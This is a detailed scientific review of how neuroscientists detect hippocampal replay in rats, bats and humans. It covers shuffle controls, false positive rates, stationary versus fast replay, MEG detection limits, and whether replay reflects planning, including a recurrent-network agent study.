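Maboudi and colleagues adjusted the congruence threshold so that both methods labelled 57 per cent of bursts as replay. The methods then agreed on 60.9 per cent of the bursts, only about 10 percentage points above the 51 per cent expected if each had picked its 57 per cent at random.

The team also asked eight people, mostly graduate students, to judge the bursts by eye. A majority of them called only 24 per cent of the bursts replay. When the thresholds were set so that each method also called 24 per cent replay, the two methods agreed with each other on about 70 per cent of bursts, and each agreed with the human scorers about equally often. Picking bursts at random would give about 64 per cent agreement. Most of the agreement is over bursts that neither method calls replay. The overlap is statistically well beyond chance, but the figures imply that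 only about three in eight of the bursts one method called replay were also replay according to the other.

It's hard to say which method is right. Neither matched the human scorers significantly better than the other, though the scorers saw only the positions decoded from place fields, which ought to favour the place-field method. A reviewer objected that human judgement is too subjective to be a standard. Maboudi and colleagues replied that they had included it to show that no sharp line separates replay from everything else, and the gap between 24 and 57 per cent supports this. They recommend treating congruence as a matter of degree.

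Chen and colleagues had earlier compared the two approaches on data where they knew the right answer. They cut recordings of running rats into short pieces, typically ten bins long, and reversed about half of them to imitate bursts in sleep. The place-field decoder did well when many neurons were active. The hidden Markov model without place fields located the rat more accurately when fewer than roughly half of the neurons were active, and also when many of the neurons had no place field. The team attributes this to the model not needing an accurate place field for every neuron.

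It still needs enough active neurons, though. When a different random 30 per cent of them was active in each piece (here 100 bins long), its median error rose from 8.5 to 12.5 centimetres. The spikes also came from running rats and were altered to resemble sleep, so the comparison shows how well the methods cope with sparse data, but not which is better at recognising real replay.

### Other mazes and sleep

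Maboudi and colleagues also tried their method, with 50 latent states, on four rats searching a two-metre-square arena for rewards. The transitions were less sparse than on the straight track, as expected, because a rat in an open arena can leave each place in many directions. The latent states again matched locations, and the congruent bursts overlapped significantly with the 27 per cent of bursts that place-field decoding had identified as trajectories.

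Their most useful test concerned replay of a maze the rat was not in. A rat explored a new W-shaped maze and then a familiar one, and the team fitted a model to bursts recorded in the familiar maze. They then removed the bursts that decoded as replay of that maze and refitted the model. In most straight-track sessions the same step ruined the model, but here its quality fell slowly, so the remaining bursts still contained sequences. When they instead removed the bursts that decoded as replay of the new maze, quality fell quickly.

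Some single bursts also looked like noise when decoded with the familiar maze's place fields, but they were congruent, and decoding them with the new maze's place fields revealed a clear path. This is good evidence that the congruence test can find replay that the usual method misses. However, it comes from one rat on one day, and the team could identify the path only because they also had place fields from the new maze.

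They had no such help for sleep. One animal explored a box containing three objects and then slept for about four hours. The sleep bursts were more congruent than shuffled ones, so they contained some consistent order. The journal's editors asked whether the sequences might reflect exploration of the box, even if the animal did not remember the objects. The model could not settle this, and the paper leaves the link to memory for further work.

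### Label-free methods from 2024 to 2026

Luo, Giri and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Poisson Gaussian-Process Latent Variable Model for Unsupervised Neural Decoding*, replaced the list of latent states with a continuous space in which similar firing patterns lie close together. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2018 model. They fitted their model to spikes from a rat running in two mazes, without using information about the rat's position or which maze it was in. In the resulting space, the firing patterns formed two separate clusters, one for each maze, and position changed smoothly along each.

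The team then checked whether new activity moved along the learned shapes in small steps, as a real run should. A held-out run passed easily. When they shuffled the order of its time bins, the points stayed in the right area but jumped around. When they instead shifted each neuron's spikes in time independently, the activity still landed in the right maze's cluster. So average firing rates are enough to tell the mazes apart, and a burst that matches a maze does not necessarily replay a route through it.

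Luo and colleagues also designed the method for bursts, but that part uses behaviour. Bursts are compressed in time, so the team chose a bin size by comparing the timing of pairs of place cells in bursts and during running. They needed the rat's position to identify those cells and to exclude pairs whose fields were far apart.

Their model also assumes that activity changes smoothly, which may be wrong for a resting animal. *Latent variable model with jumps reveals rich dynamics in hippocampal activity* (Zheng, 2025) presented a model whose latent state can either drift or jump. This latent state explained the firing of hippocampal neurons better than the animal's position did. It sometimes changed abruptly and stayed changed even while the animal was still. Some of these jumps came as the animal began to move, but others matched nothing visible in its behaviour. The unexplained jumps could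 reflect something internal that position labels would miss, though it is not yet known what.

The most thorough recent example, *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, used recordings from the striatum. Researchers trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order. They then fitted a model called PP-Seq to spikes recorded during the task, without giving it any information about behaviour. PP-Seq assigns each spike either to one of several repeating sequences or to the background, and it found six types of sequence. When the researchers compared these with video of the mice, different types corresponded to different parts of the task.

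Next they held the model fixed and searched the spikes from later sleep. The same sequences appeared there, but not in shuffled sleep data. When several types of sequence occurred together, they usually followed the order of the task. This is useful evidence beyond the order of spikes within each sequence. PP-Seq was more accurate and more sensitive than two template-based decoders on simulated data with known replays. On the real recordings, one of those decoders also found most of the replays PP-Seq found.

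The researchers acknowledge that a method like this can find sequences unrelated to the behaviour of interest, which is its main weakness. They think it suits repetitive tasks like theirs best. In some of their mice, video showed that certain sequences matched grooming and had nothing to do with the ports.

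## How do researchers tell real replay from an artefact of the method?

Researchers have no independent way to check what, if anything, a burst of spikes during rest replays. Most therefore rely on shuffles, as Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*. They usually accept an event as replay if it scores higher than 95 per cent of its shuffled versions.

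In most papers, "replay" means an event that would be rare by chance, and the shuffle determines what counts as chance. The choice of shuffle has affected the answers to some basic questions, including how much replay stays at one location and whether replay can occur before the experience.

### What each shuffle destroys

Five shuffles are common.

| What researchers scramble | What this destroys | What it preserves |
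|---|---|---|
| The order of the time bins in an event | The order of the activity, including bursts that last several bins | Which neurons fire together in each bin |
| Neuron identities, by giving each neuron another's spikes | The link between spikes and place fields | The timing of every spike |
| Place fields, by sliding each one a random distance along the track | The arrangement of the fields | All the spikes, and the shape of each field |
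| Spike times, by shifting each neuron's spikes by a different amount | The timing of neurons relative to each other | Each neuron's own firing pattern |
| Decoded positions, by sliding each bin's probabilities along the track | The continuity from bin to bin | How precisely each bin indicates a position |

The congruence test differs from all five, because it scrambles the model's transitions and leaves the data alone.

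Whether an event counts as replay can depend on how the data are shuffled. Suppose neurons A, B and C have place fields in that order along a track, and each fires in two neighbouring time bins during an event, giving the sequence AABBCC. The six bins can be arranged in 90 orders, and only two of them, AABBCC and CCBBAA, are perfect runs along the track. About 2 per cent of time-bin shuffles therefore score as well as the real event, so it passes a 5 per cent threshold. Swapping the neurons' identities instead gives only six orders. Two of those are perfect runs, so a third of the shuffles score as well as the real event and it fails.

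If the three neurons fired in short bursts unrelated to any route, a third of these events would be perfect runs by chance, and all of those would pass the time-bin test. Real sequences can pass both tests if enough neurons take part, because with five neurons, only 2 of the 120 possible orders are perfect runs.

*Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics* (2024) argues instead that the time-bin shuffle is the safe one, because it changes only the order of the time bins and leaves the decoded probabilities within each bin intact. Swapping neuron identities can blur the decoded position in every bin, because it separates neurons with neighbouring fields, which often fire together. A real event might then score higher than its shuffled versions because its decoded positions are sharper, even if they come in no particular order.

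Both concerns are reasonable, and no single shuffle addresses both. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (2018) treats each shuffle as a different assumption about what would happen by chance, and suggests accepting only events that pass several shuffle tests.

### Does most replay stand still?

Earlier studies had found replay in only about 5 to 45 per cent of ripples, typically moving at around 10 metres a second. In *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) suspected that the usual straight-line tests were missing real replay, because they reject events that pause, turn back or stay in one place.

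The team used a switching model, in which a latent state called a regime selects how the decoded position can change. The model has three regimes:

- In the stationary regime, the position stays where it is.
- In the continuous regime, it takes a random step, usually of less than 5 centimetres in each 2-millisecond bin.
- In the fragmented regime, it can jump anywhere on the track with equal probability.

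The probability of staying in the same regime is 0.98 per bin, which makes the average stay 100 milliseconds. The model gives a joint posterior over position and regime. The team labelled a moment with a regime when that regime's probability reached 0.8. If neither the stationary nor the continuous regime reached 0.8 alone but their sum did, the team labelled the moment a mixture of the two, which corresponds to slow movement.

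Ten awake rats on a W-shaped track produced 25,844 ripples. Of these, 86 per cent had spatially coherent content, meaning that at some point the decoded position was stationary or moved without large jumps. Only 17 per cent had fast continuous movement. The most common kind of ripple contained only slow movement, typically below 1 metre a second, which is within the range of a rat's own speed. Most of this slow content represented places away from the rat's current position, at an average distance of 52 centimetres.

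A ripple counted as coherent if any part of it met the criterion, however briefly. The criterion is also fairly easy to meet, as the team's own shuffles show. In two recording sessions, they rearranged the rat's runs and shifted the positions within them, which breaks the link between spikes and places but keeps the local patterns of firing. The share of coherent ripples fell from 99 to 71 per cent in one session and from 95 to 63 per cent in the other. The real data clearly contain more coherent ripples than expected by chance, but a coherent label on a single ripple is weak evidence that it is real replay.

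Wu and Wei made chance levels central to their analysis. Their model also has three regimes, but its moving regime has a steady drift as well as random steps:

dz = λ dt + σ dW

Here z is the decoded position, λ is the drift, σ sets the size of the random steps, and dW is random noise. The drift measures the speed of the replay and σ measures how erratic it is. Wu and Wei fitted both to each ripple separately, along with the probability of staying in a regime. Denovellis and colleagues had set their values by hand and had no drift term, which Wu and Wei think could make replay look slower than it is.

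Their shuffled data looked much the same as the real data, in which 52.8 per cent of awake ripples had more than 50 milliseconds of stationary content. That figure had at first seemed to agree with the earlier study. The table gives the percentage of ripples above the 50-millisecond threshold.

| | Real data | Time bins shuffled | Neuron identities shuffled | Place fields shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
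| Awake | 52.8 | 55.7 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Later sleep | 45.8 | 38.3 | 41.8 | 40.7 |

Wu and Wei suggest two reasons why scrambled data might look stationary. Place fields may cluster in one part of the track, which draws the decoded position there in successive time bins. Or a few neurons may fire at a high rate throughout the ripple and keep the decoded position at their place fields.

They conclude that only around 5 per cent of ripples are truly stationary, but that figure may be too low. The time-bin shuffle is a poor control here, because rearranging the bins changes nothing if they all represent the same place. With the other two shuffles, the share of awake ripples that pass as stationary is 8 to 9 percentage points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data. That difference understates the true share, since some truly stationary ripples would have passed by chance anyway. If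 16 per cent of awake ripples were truly stationary and the rest behaved like shuffled data, about 53 per cent would pass, as observed. The same calculation gives 7 to 9 per cent for sleep ripples.

This kind of correction doesn't reconcile the two studies. Most of the coherent ripples in the two test sessions of Denovellis and colleagues would still count as genuine if the correction were applied to their shuffles. But the studies differ in many other ways.

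| | Denovellis and colleagues | Wu and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| Rats and task | 10 rats alternating between the arms of a W-shaped track | 4 rats running back and forth on a straight track |
| Ripples | 25,844 awake | 1,412 awake and 15,111 in later sleep |
| Minimum ripple strength | 2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
| Spikes | Unsorted, from CA1, CA2 and CA3 | Sorted into neurons, from CA1 |
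| Time bin | 2 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Movement settings | Set by hand | Fitted to each ripple |

Unsorted spikes provide more data because they include spikes that researchers can't assign to a particular neuron. A rat on a W-shaped track also has to choose between arms, which might lead it to represent single places such as the choice point more often. The stationary content that Denovellis and colleagues found far from the rat was usually at a choice point or a reward. Separating these explanations would require running both decoders on the same recordings, which neither study did.

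Stationary replay is at least biologically plausible. Ji, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation*, simulated a network of place cells that become less excitable as they fire. When this effect is weak, the activity stays at one place, and when it is stronger, the activity moves along the track or makes long jumps. One mechanism could therefore produce all these regimes, but the simulation doesn't show which decoded events are real.

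### How fast is replay?

The evidence for fast replay is firmer. Wu and Wei selected the ripples that had at least 50 milliseconds in the moving regime, which were 45 per cent of the awake ripples and 15 per cent of those in later sleep. Replay in these ripples moved at an average of 4.7 metres a second when the rats were awake and 4.0 in sleep, while the rats ran at an average of 0.53.

Random steps can add up to an apparent speed even if there is no drift. To check for this, Wu and Wei fitted a pure random walk to each selected ripple and simulated new paths from it. Those paths averaged only 1.5 metres a second, so random steps alone are unlikely to explain the speed of the real paths.

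Still, the average of 4.7 metres a second does not cover all replay, and would tend to leave out slow replay. In short events the model does not reliably distinguish slow movement from none, and Wu and Wei counted these ambiguous bins as stationary. Slow replay is the kind that Denovellis and colleagues found most often, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

A related dispute is over whether replay moves in a consistent direction at all. Stella and colleagues had reported that replay in sleep, after rats foraged in an open arena, resembled a random walk. In a random walk, the typical distance covered grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far. With a steady drift, the average squared distance after a time Δt is instead

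(λΔt)² + σ²Δt

and the first term dominates as time passes. On a graph of distance against time with logarithmic scales, a random walk has a slope of 0.5 and steady movement has a slope of 1. Wu and Wei's moving ripples had slopes of 0.89 when awake and 0.75 in sleep. They decoded the paths with a model that had no drift, so that the decoder would not create the result. Choosing ripples in the moving regime must still have favoured a steep slope.

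The slope for all the sleep ripples together was 0.57, close to that of a random walk. But this figure combined moving ripples with stationary ones, whose slope was 0.21, and ones that jumped about, whose slope was 0.39. A mixture of different events can therefore look like a single random process. Wu and Wei suggest this may also have happened in the open arena, though they tested only straight tracks.

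### How many detected replays are false?

Takigawa and colleagues checked replay detection against information that the detector doesn't use. Five rats each ran on two new tracks and then rested. The researchers used a standard test, based on the order of the decoded positions, to label events as replay of track 1 or track 2. Then, ignoring the order, they added up the decoded probability for each track in each event and took the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals. They used only neurons with place fields on both tracks, so that a neuron active on only one track couldn't decide the result.

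If the labels are right, events labelled as track 1 should have higher ratios on average than events labelled as track 2. If the detected events are noise, the difference should be about zero.

The team tried this on real events and on events with shuffled neuron identities. As they made the detection threshold stricter, the sequence scores of the surviving shuffled events rose, but the difference between tracks stayed near zero. In the real data, the difference grew. A high sequence score alone therefore doesn't establish that replay is real, because a strict threshold also selects high scores from noise.

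The check can confirm which track the neurons represented, but not that they replayed a route along it. This is because average firing rates alone may be enough to distinguish the tracks, as they were for the two mazes in Luo and colleagues' study.

The team also used the shuffled events to estimate the false positive rate. At a nominal threshold of 5 per cent, 7.5 per cent of them passed as replay of a given track by the standard for awake events, and 8.7 per cent by the standard for later rest. The team had to lower the thresholds to 3.2 and 2.8 per cent to get an actual rate of 5 per cent.

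These figures are the share of noise events that pass the test, not the share of detected replays that are false. With two tracks, noise has two chances to pass, so about 15 per cent of awake noise events would pass. About 40 per cent of the awake candidates passed. If 29 of every 100 candidates were genuine and all of them passed, about 11 of the other 71 would pass by chance. That would make 40 in total, and roughly a quarter of the detected replays would be false. The share would be lower if the test missed some genuine replays.

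The false positive rate ranged from 2 to 18 per cent across detection methods. One of the worst methods compared the order of all the spikes in an event with the order of the place fields, and it wrongly classed about 17 per cent of noise events as replay. Place cells often fire several spikes in quick succession, and the method counted each spike as separate evidence. Using only one spike per neuron lowered the rate to between 5 and 6 per cent.

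Of the four shuffles Takigawa and colleagues tested, the time-bin shuffle, used alone, had the highest false positive rate and separated the two tracks least well. They measured that rate on noise made by swapping neuron identities, a method the shuffle's defenders distrust. But they found similarly high rates when they took the place fields from a different recording session instead, so an objection to the swapping seems weak.

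Requiring an event to pass several shuffles helped detect replay. At the nominal threshold, about half of the candidate events passed a single place-field shuffle, while 40 per cent passed a pair of shuffles. The team then adjusted the thresholds so that both methods let through the same amount of noise. With these thresholds, 32 per cent passed the single shuffle and 35 per cent passed the pair, so using the pair detected more replay even though it had looked stricter at first.

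Ripple strength mattered more in later rest than on the track. For rest events with ripples weaker than five standard deviations, the difference between tracks was close to zero, as it would be for noise. Awake events showed a difference even when the ripple was weak, which fits Widloski and Foster's finding of awake replay without ripples. Searching for replay without considering ripples may therefore be reasonable in awake animals but risky in resting ones.

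Even careful methods can give different results on the same recordings. Forli and colleagues identified replays in bats from the order in which neurons fired. When they decoded position instead, they found about 30 per cent more replays, and the share that ran forward fell from 71 to 57 per cent. Both results support the existence of replay in bats, but the balance between forward and reverse replay is much less certain.

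Researchers can also test a method on data in which any positive result must be false. In *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017) did this with methods for detecting whether place cells replay in step with grid cells, which lie in the nearby entorhinal cortex and fire at many regularly spaced locations. They paired place cells from five rats with grid cells from five others, recorded at different times. Coordinated replay was impossible, but some published methods still detected it in a significant proportion of cases. Stricter criteria for replay and a minimum number of spikes removed most of these false results.

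A simpler precaution is to fix the criteria before looking at the data of interest. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, the researchers used awake events and periods of random noise to set the threshold for one of their comparison decoders before applying it to sleep, so they could not adjust the threshold to get the result they wanted.

### Can replay occur before the experience?

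Some researchers have reported hippocampal sequences during sleep that match a track the animal has not yet visited, which they call preplay. If preplay is common, some sequences that look like memories of a run might have existed before the run.

Wu and Wei examined 6,749 ripples from sleep before the rats ran on the track. About 10 per cent contained at least 20 milliseconds of movement along the track, compared with 18 per cent in later sleep and 50 per cent when the rats were awake. The pre-run ripples contained more movement than the time-bin shuffle, but not significantly more than the neuron-identity or place-field shuffles. Awake and later-sleep ripples exceeded all three shuffles. Earlier studies of preplay had disagreed, and Wu and Wei think the choice of shuffle may explain why.

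As the AABBCC example shows, neurons that fire in bursts can pass the time-bin shuffle test without representing a route, and Wu and Wei give a similar warning. Even by this lenient standard, long sequences were rare before the run. The excess of ripples with more than 100 milliseconds of movement was 0.6 per cent before the run, compared with 4.2 per cent in later sleep and 16 per cent when awake. Some of the early sequences might also be ordinary replay of a similar place the rat already knew.

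Takigawa and colleagues found less evidence of preplay in different rats. After they matched the false positive rates, every method they tried detected preplay in about 10 per cent of candidate events, the rate expected by chance with two tracks. The difference between tracks was about zero. The two studies suggest that some weak structure may exist before the experience, but they give little support to the idea that preplay is a common counterpart of replay.

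### Inserting known replay into real recordings

A detector also needs to find replay when it is there. Chen and colleagues tested this by cutting up recordings of running rats to imitate sleep. Researchers can also add artificial replay to a real resting recording, and they could adapt this test for an AI agent's activations.

In *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026) did this with people. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. MEG is fast enough to follow replay but can't pick out single neurons, so researchers train a classifier to recognise the brain's response to each of several pictures, then check whether those responses recur in a meaningful order during rest.

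The standard method for finding the order comes from *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* (Liu, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) and uses two stages of regression. The first estimates how well the decoded presence of each picture predicts that of each other picture a fixed time later, which produces a table similar to a transition matrix. The second measures how closely this table matches the order that the participants learned. To estimate the result expected by chance, researchers shuffle the picture labels and repeat the second stage.

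Participants in the study by Kern and colleagues learned links between ten pictures and then rested for eight minutes. For the 21 people in the final analysis, the classifiers identified the right picture 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. But the team found no sign of replay during the rest period.

To find out what this meant, the researchers used a resting recording made before the participants had seen any of the pictures. They inserted pairs of each person's brain responses to the pictures into the recording, with the two responses in each pair 80 milliseconds apart and in the learned order, and varied the number of pairs.

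The method detected the artificial replay only when there were about 80 pairs a minute throughout the eight minutes, or about 130 with a stricter threshold. In resting people, electrodes inside the brain have detected only about 1.5 to 4 ripples a minute. Nobody knows how closely ripples correspond to the replay that MEG might detect, but if the rates are at all similar, the method would have missed the replay. The failure to find replay is therefore very weak evidence that none took place.

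Simulations had made the method look much more sensitive. Kern and colleagues repeated the test with entirely artificial data, and 9 to 13 replays a minute were now enough. They found two main reasons for the gap:

- Real brains have strong rhythms, especially at around ten cycles a second. These can make the decoded pictures seem to follow one another at regular intervals even when there is no replay, and the artificial recordings had almost none of this background.
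- The artificial brain responses were too easy to tell apart. On a measure of how far the classifier separated the correct picture from the others, they scored 0.38, compared with 0.11 for real responses to pictures and 0.14 for the responses inserted into real recordings.

Demonstration code for the method had also inserted 2,000 replays a minute, a rate at which almost any method would succeed.

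Even the test with real recordings may overestimate how well the method detects replay, because it used responses to pictures that people were looking at, and a memory that returns during rest probably produces a weaker signal. On the other hand, each artificial replay had only two pictures, and longer sequences would be easier to find. Replay might also come in short bursts, which an average over eight minutes would dilute. The team tested one set of analysis choices on a fairly small group, so the exact threshold may not apply to other studies.

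A link between replay and memory was even harder to detect. The team inserted more replay for people who remembered less, but could not reliably detect that relationship even at 200 replays a minute, because the scores already varied so much between people before any replay was added. They estimate that a study would need about 160 participants to have a good chance of finding such a link, even with very frequent replay. Earlier studies typically had 20 to 40.

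The same caution applies to replay in rats. Wu and Wei checked their model on simulated spikes from 120 neurons, with identically shaped place fields spread evenly along the track. The model recovered the drift well and could usually identify the regime. But the simulation lacks the uneven place fields and the few very active cells that Wu and Wei suspect make shuffled data look stationary. Inserting known sequences into real spikes recorded at rest would be a harder test, and might help settle how much replay is really stationary.

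## Does replay show what an animal plans to do?

Correctly decoding a replayed route to a food well doesn't show whether the rat uses the replay to choose where to go. If the rat then walks to that well, the replay might have helped it choose. But another part of the brain might already have made the choice, or the hippocampus might keep replaying that well because the rat has often found food there. The spikes could look the same in all three cases.

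Researchers have two main accounts of what awake replay is for. According to the planning account, replay brings up possible routes for the animal to choose between, so its content should influence what the animal does next. According to the memory account, replay strengthens or updates memories for later use and may be unrelated to the next choice. Replay could serve planning at some moments and memory at others.

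### Sequences that lead to a remembered goal

The best-known evidence for planning comes from *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013). Pfeiffer and Foster recorded four rats in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells, any of which could hold liquid chocolate. The rats alternated between searching for chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning to a "Home" well, which the experimenters moved each day. For the first 19 trials of a day, each search ended at a different well, so every trip back to Home was a new combination of start and finish.

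The team recorded up to 250 neurons at once and decoded 2,028 sequences, each lasting about a tenth of a second on average. Sequences that began while the rat was away from Home ended at Home more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take more closely than the path it had just taken, even on the first 19 trials.

Frequent replay of a place where a rat often finds food could reflect either a plan to go there or a simple record of past rewards. When the rats left for somewhere other than Home, the replayed sequences still matched the path they were about to take, and Home appeared in them less. These trips better distinguish the two explanations, because a record of past rewards would not change with the rat's next move.

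The open arena had no obstacles, so it could not show whether replay sequences would go around one. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, tested this by placing six transparent barriers in an arena with 12 possible barrier positions, which allows 924 layouts. Most sessions had a new layout, and every session had a new Home well. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, replay fitted the real layout better than 95 per cent of the others. Chance would produce one or two such sessions. Most place fields stayed the same from one layout to the next, so the replayed routes changed much more than the underlying map did.

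The rats were also more likely to visit Home after a replay that ended there. But the barrier result shows only that replay reflects which routes are currently open, which makes a replayed route more useful as a plan. It doesn't show that the rat follows that route.

### Replay when planning pays

Another way to test the planning account is to vary how useful planning is. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, using MEG to measure brain activity in 24 people. Each person learned two separate "worlds", each with two paths. A path was a fixed series of three pictures followed by a reward of 0 to 9 points. The rewards drifted over time. Each world also had two starting screens, which showed different pairs of shapes but led to the same two paths.

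If a path had just given a high reward, the person could repeat the choice when the same screen came up again, but when the other screen came up, they had to work out which of the new shapes led to that path. Forward replay of the current world's paths, with about 70 milliseconds between pictures, was stronger before these harder choices. Replay of the other world's paths did not increase.

The increase was similar for the path the person went on to choose and the path they rejected. We'd expect this if people were comparing their options, but it means the increase did not predict which one they would take. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that people did not strictly need to run through the pictures, since they made only one choice per trial, at the start. Their measure also averages over several seconds, so it can't show that any particular replay led to a choice.

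The same experiment also supports the memory account. After people saw how many points they had won, backward replay of the other world was stronger if they had visited it less in recent trials. When this replay was strong, people's choices were also less erratic when they returned to that world. So replay may help people plan before a choice and preserve memories after one.

### Replay of places that no longer pay

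In both arena studies, Home was usually the rat's next destination and also the place where it had most often found food. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, used a task in which these could be different places. Their four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. After a rat found that arm, the large reward stayed there for 4 to 15 visits, then moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time for replay.

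While the rats searched for the new arm, about 20 per cent of the replays of arms represented the one that used to hold the reward, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if replay favoured no arm. The team counted only trials in which the rat had not just visited the old arm and was not about to enter it. The arm that the rat was about to enter appeared in replay more often than expected in only two of the four rats, and the effect was small. Replay continued to favour the old arm even after the rats had found the new one and were visiting it reliably.

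Replaying the old arm made no difference to how often the rats went there, which suggests they weren't replaying it as a way of planning to avoid it. Three rats replayed the correct arm about as often before errors as before correct choices, and the fourth replayed it more often before errors, so too little replay of that arm doesn't explain their mistakes either.

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to store memories, particularly of places where the rat has received a lot of reward or that it has not visited recently. They think earlier studies found so much replay of the goal because the rats had received so many rewards there. In their own rats, replay of the current goal rose consistently only after about five rewards there.

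This could explain why replay favours Home, but it doesn't explain why Pfeiffer and Foster found sequences that matched trips to other places. The tasks also differ. A rat at the centre of an eight-arm maze has to remember which arm holds the reward, but it hardly has to work out a route. Replay might matter more for planning when the route is new.

### What happens when researchers disrupt ripples?

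All these results are correlations, so researchers have to interfere with replay to find out whether it affects a choice. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, detected ripples as they began and cut them short with an electrical pulse. As a control, they gave the same pulse delayed by 150 to 250 milliseconds.

In one task, five rats collected food from four arms of an eight-arm maze and, after a short break, had to visit only the other four. In another, five rats had 25 trials each day to learn which four arms held food. The rats already knew the rules, so they only needed to remember the new locations.

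| | Ripples disrupted | Late stimulation | No stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: trials without an error | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Second task: arm visits per trial at the end of the day (4 is perfect) | 4.42 | 4.32 | 4.43 |
| Second task: trial by which the rats had learned the arms | 10.8 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and disruption also had no effect in a third task. These results seriously challenge the idea that rats need ripples to choose where to go next. But a small effect remains possible, because the 99 per cent confidence interval for the 68 per cent figure runs from 57 to 77. The stimulation also came only after a ripple had started, and it would have missed any replay that occurred without one. The tasks also didn't require the rats to find a way around new barriers.

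Ripples do seem to matter for learning. Deceuninck and Kloosterman cite earlier experiments in which rats took longer to learn an alternation task when researchers disrupted their awake ripples, and learned it faster when researchers prolonged them. That learning took days, and Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest that awake replay affects behaviour gradually, over an hour or more.

The review *Awake replay* (2025) reaches a similar view from the wider literature on rodents. It finds only marginal evidence that awake replay guides immediate decisions. It argues that replay lets animals learn from imagined experience for later use, and marks some memories to be prioritized during the sleep that follows.

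### How replay could look like planning without being a plan

The timing of a replay affects its content. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for three seconds after a rat stops moving, replay avoids the path the rat has just taken. Later in the pause, replay is mostly of past experience. Their model explains the early avoidance by neuronal fatigue, a drop in excitability after firing like the one Ji and colleagues simulated.

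If a rat leaves by a different route from the one it arrived by, fatigue alone could make its early replays resemble the path ahead more than the path behind. But fatigue doesn't obviously explain why so many of the sequences Pfeiffer and Foster found end at Home.

Ordinary memory processes could explain some of the preference for goals. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro, 2026) presents a model that links each experience to its context, a running blend of recent events. New or rewarding experiences form these links faster. When the simulated animal rests, its surroundings bring back one experience, whose context brings back another, and so on. Experiences that happened close together share much of their context, so they tend to return in order, forwards or backwards.

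Zhou and colleagues' model favours rewarded places in replay and can produce routes that the animal has never taken, although it never calculates a route's value. The main rival theory holds that the brain first replays whatever will most improve later behaviour. Zhou and colleagues object that the brain would have to know how useful a replay will be before carrying it out. Their model is meant to match the general patterns in the data, not exact numbers. It shows that several patterns that look like planning can arise without it, but it doesn't show that animals never plan.

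Other evidence suggests that replay helps update the hippocampal map. Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, trained four rats to avoid maze arms where they received shocks. Some place cells changed their firing as the rats learned, and these cells took part in replay more than stable cells did. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* reports that place cells can develop new activity at the locations where they fired during replay. A replay could therefore help a rat find its way later without being a plan for its next move.

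### An artificial agent that learned when to simulate

In an artificial agent, researchers can directly test what a simulated route does. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to find a hidden reward in a maze of 16 squares. The agent had 20 seconds in each maze to reach the reward as many times as it could. Each time it did, it reappeared at a random square and had to find its way back.

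At each step, the agent could move, which took 400 milliseconds, or simulate a route, which took 120. To simulate a route, the network chose up to eight imaginary moves, using its own predictions of where each would lead. It then received those moves as an extra input, along with a prediction of whether they reached the reward. The designers built in this ability, but the agent had to learn when to use it and what to do with the result. After training on eight million mazes, it ran a simulation on about 30 per cent of its steps.

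The team then tested what the simulations did:

- They made the agent run a set number of simulations before it set off. The more it ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to reach the reward.
- They let it run the simulations but blanked out the results. Most of the benefit disappeared, so it came from the content of the simulations and not just from extra computing time.
- They prevented simulations altogether, or kept the number the same but shuffled when they happened. In both cases the agent collected fewer rewards.
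- They compared simulations that reached the reward with ones that did not, starting from the same situation. After a success, the agent was more likely to make the first simulated move. After a failure, it was less likely to.

These simulations meet the definition of a plan because they represent future steps and changing them changes what the agent does. But the agent does not always intend to take the route it simulates, since a failed simulation steers the agent away from that route. Someone who decoded only the route, without knowing whether the agent expected it to succeed, could easily predict the wrong move.

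Jensen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the rat recordings from the barrier experiment. The first step of a replay matched the rat's next step more often when the replay reached Home without crossing a wall. Successful replays might influence the rat, or a rat already inclined to go the right way might tend both to replay that route and to take it.

To separate these explanations, the team looked at series of at least three replays during a single pause. If each replay improves the rat's choice of route, later replays should reach Home more often. The third replay reached Home significantly more often than the first (P = 0.009), but the evidence for the second was weaker (P = 0.068).

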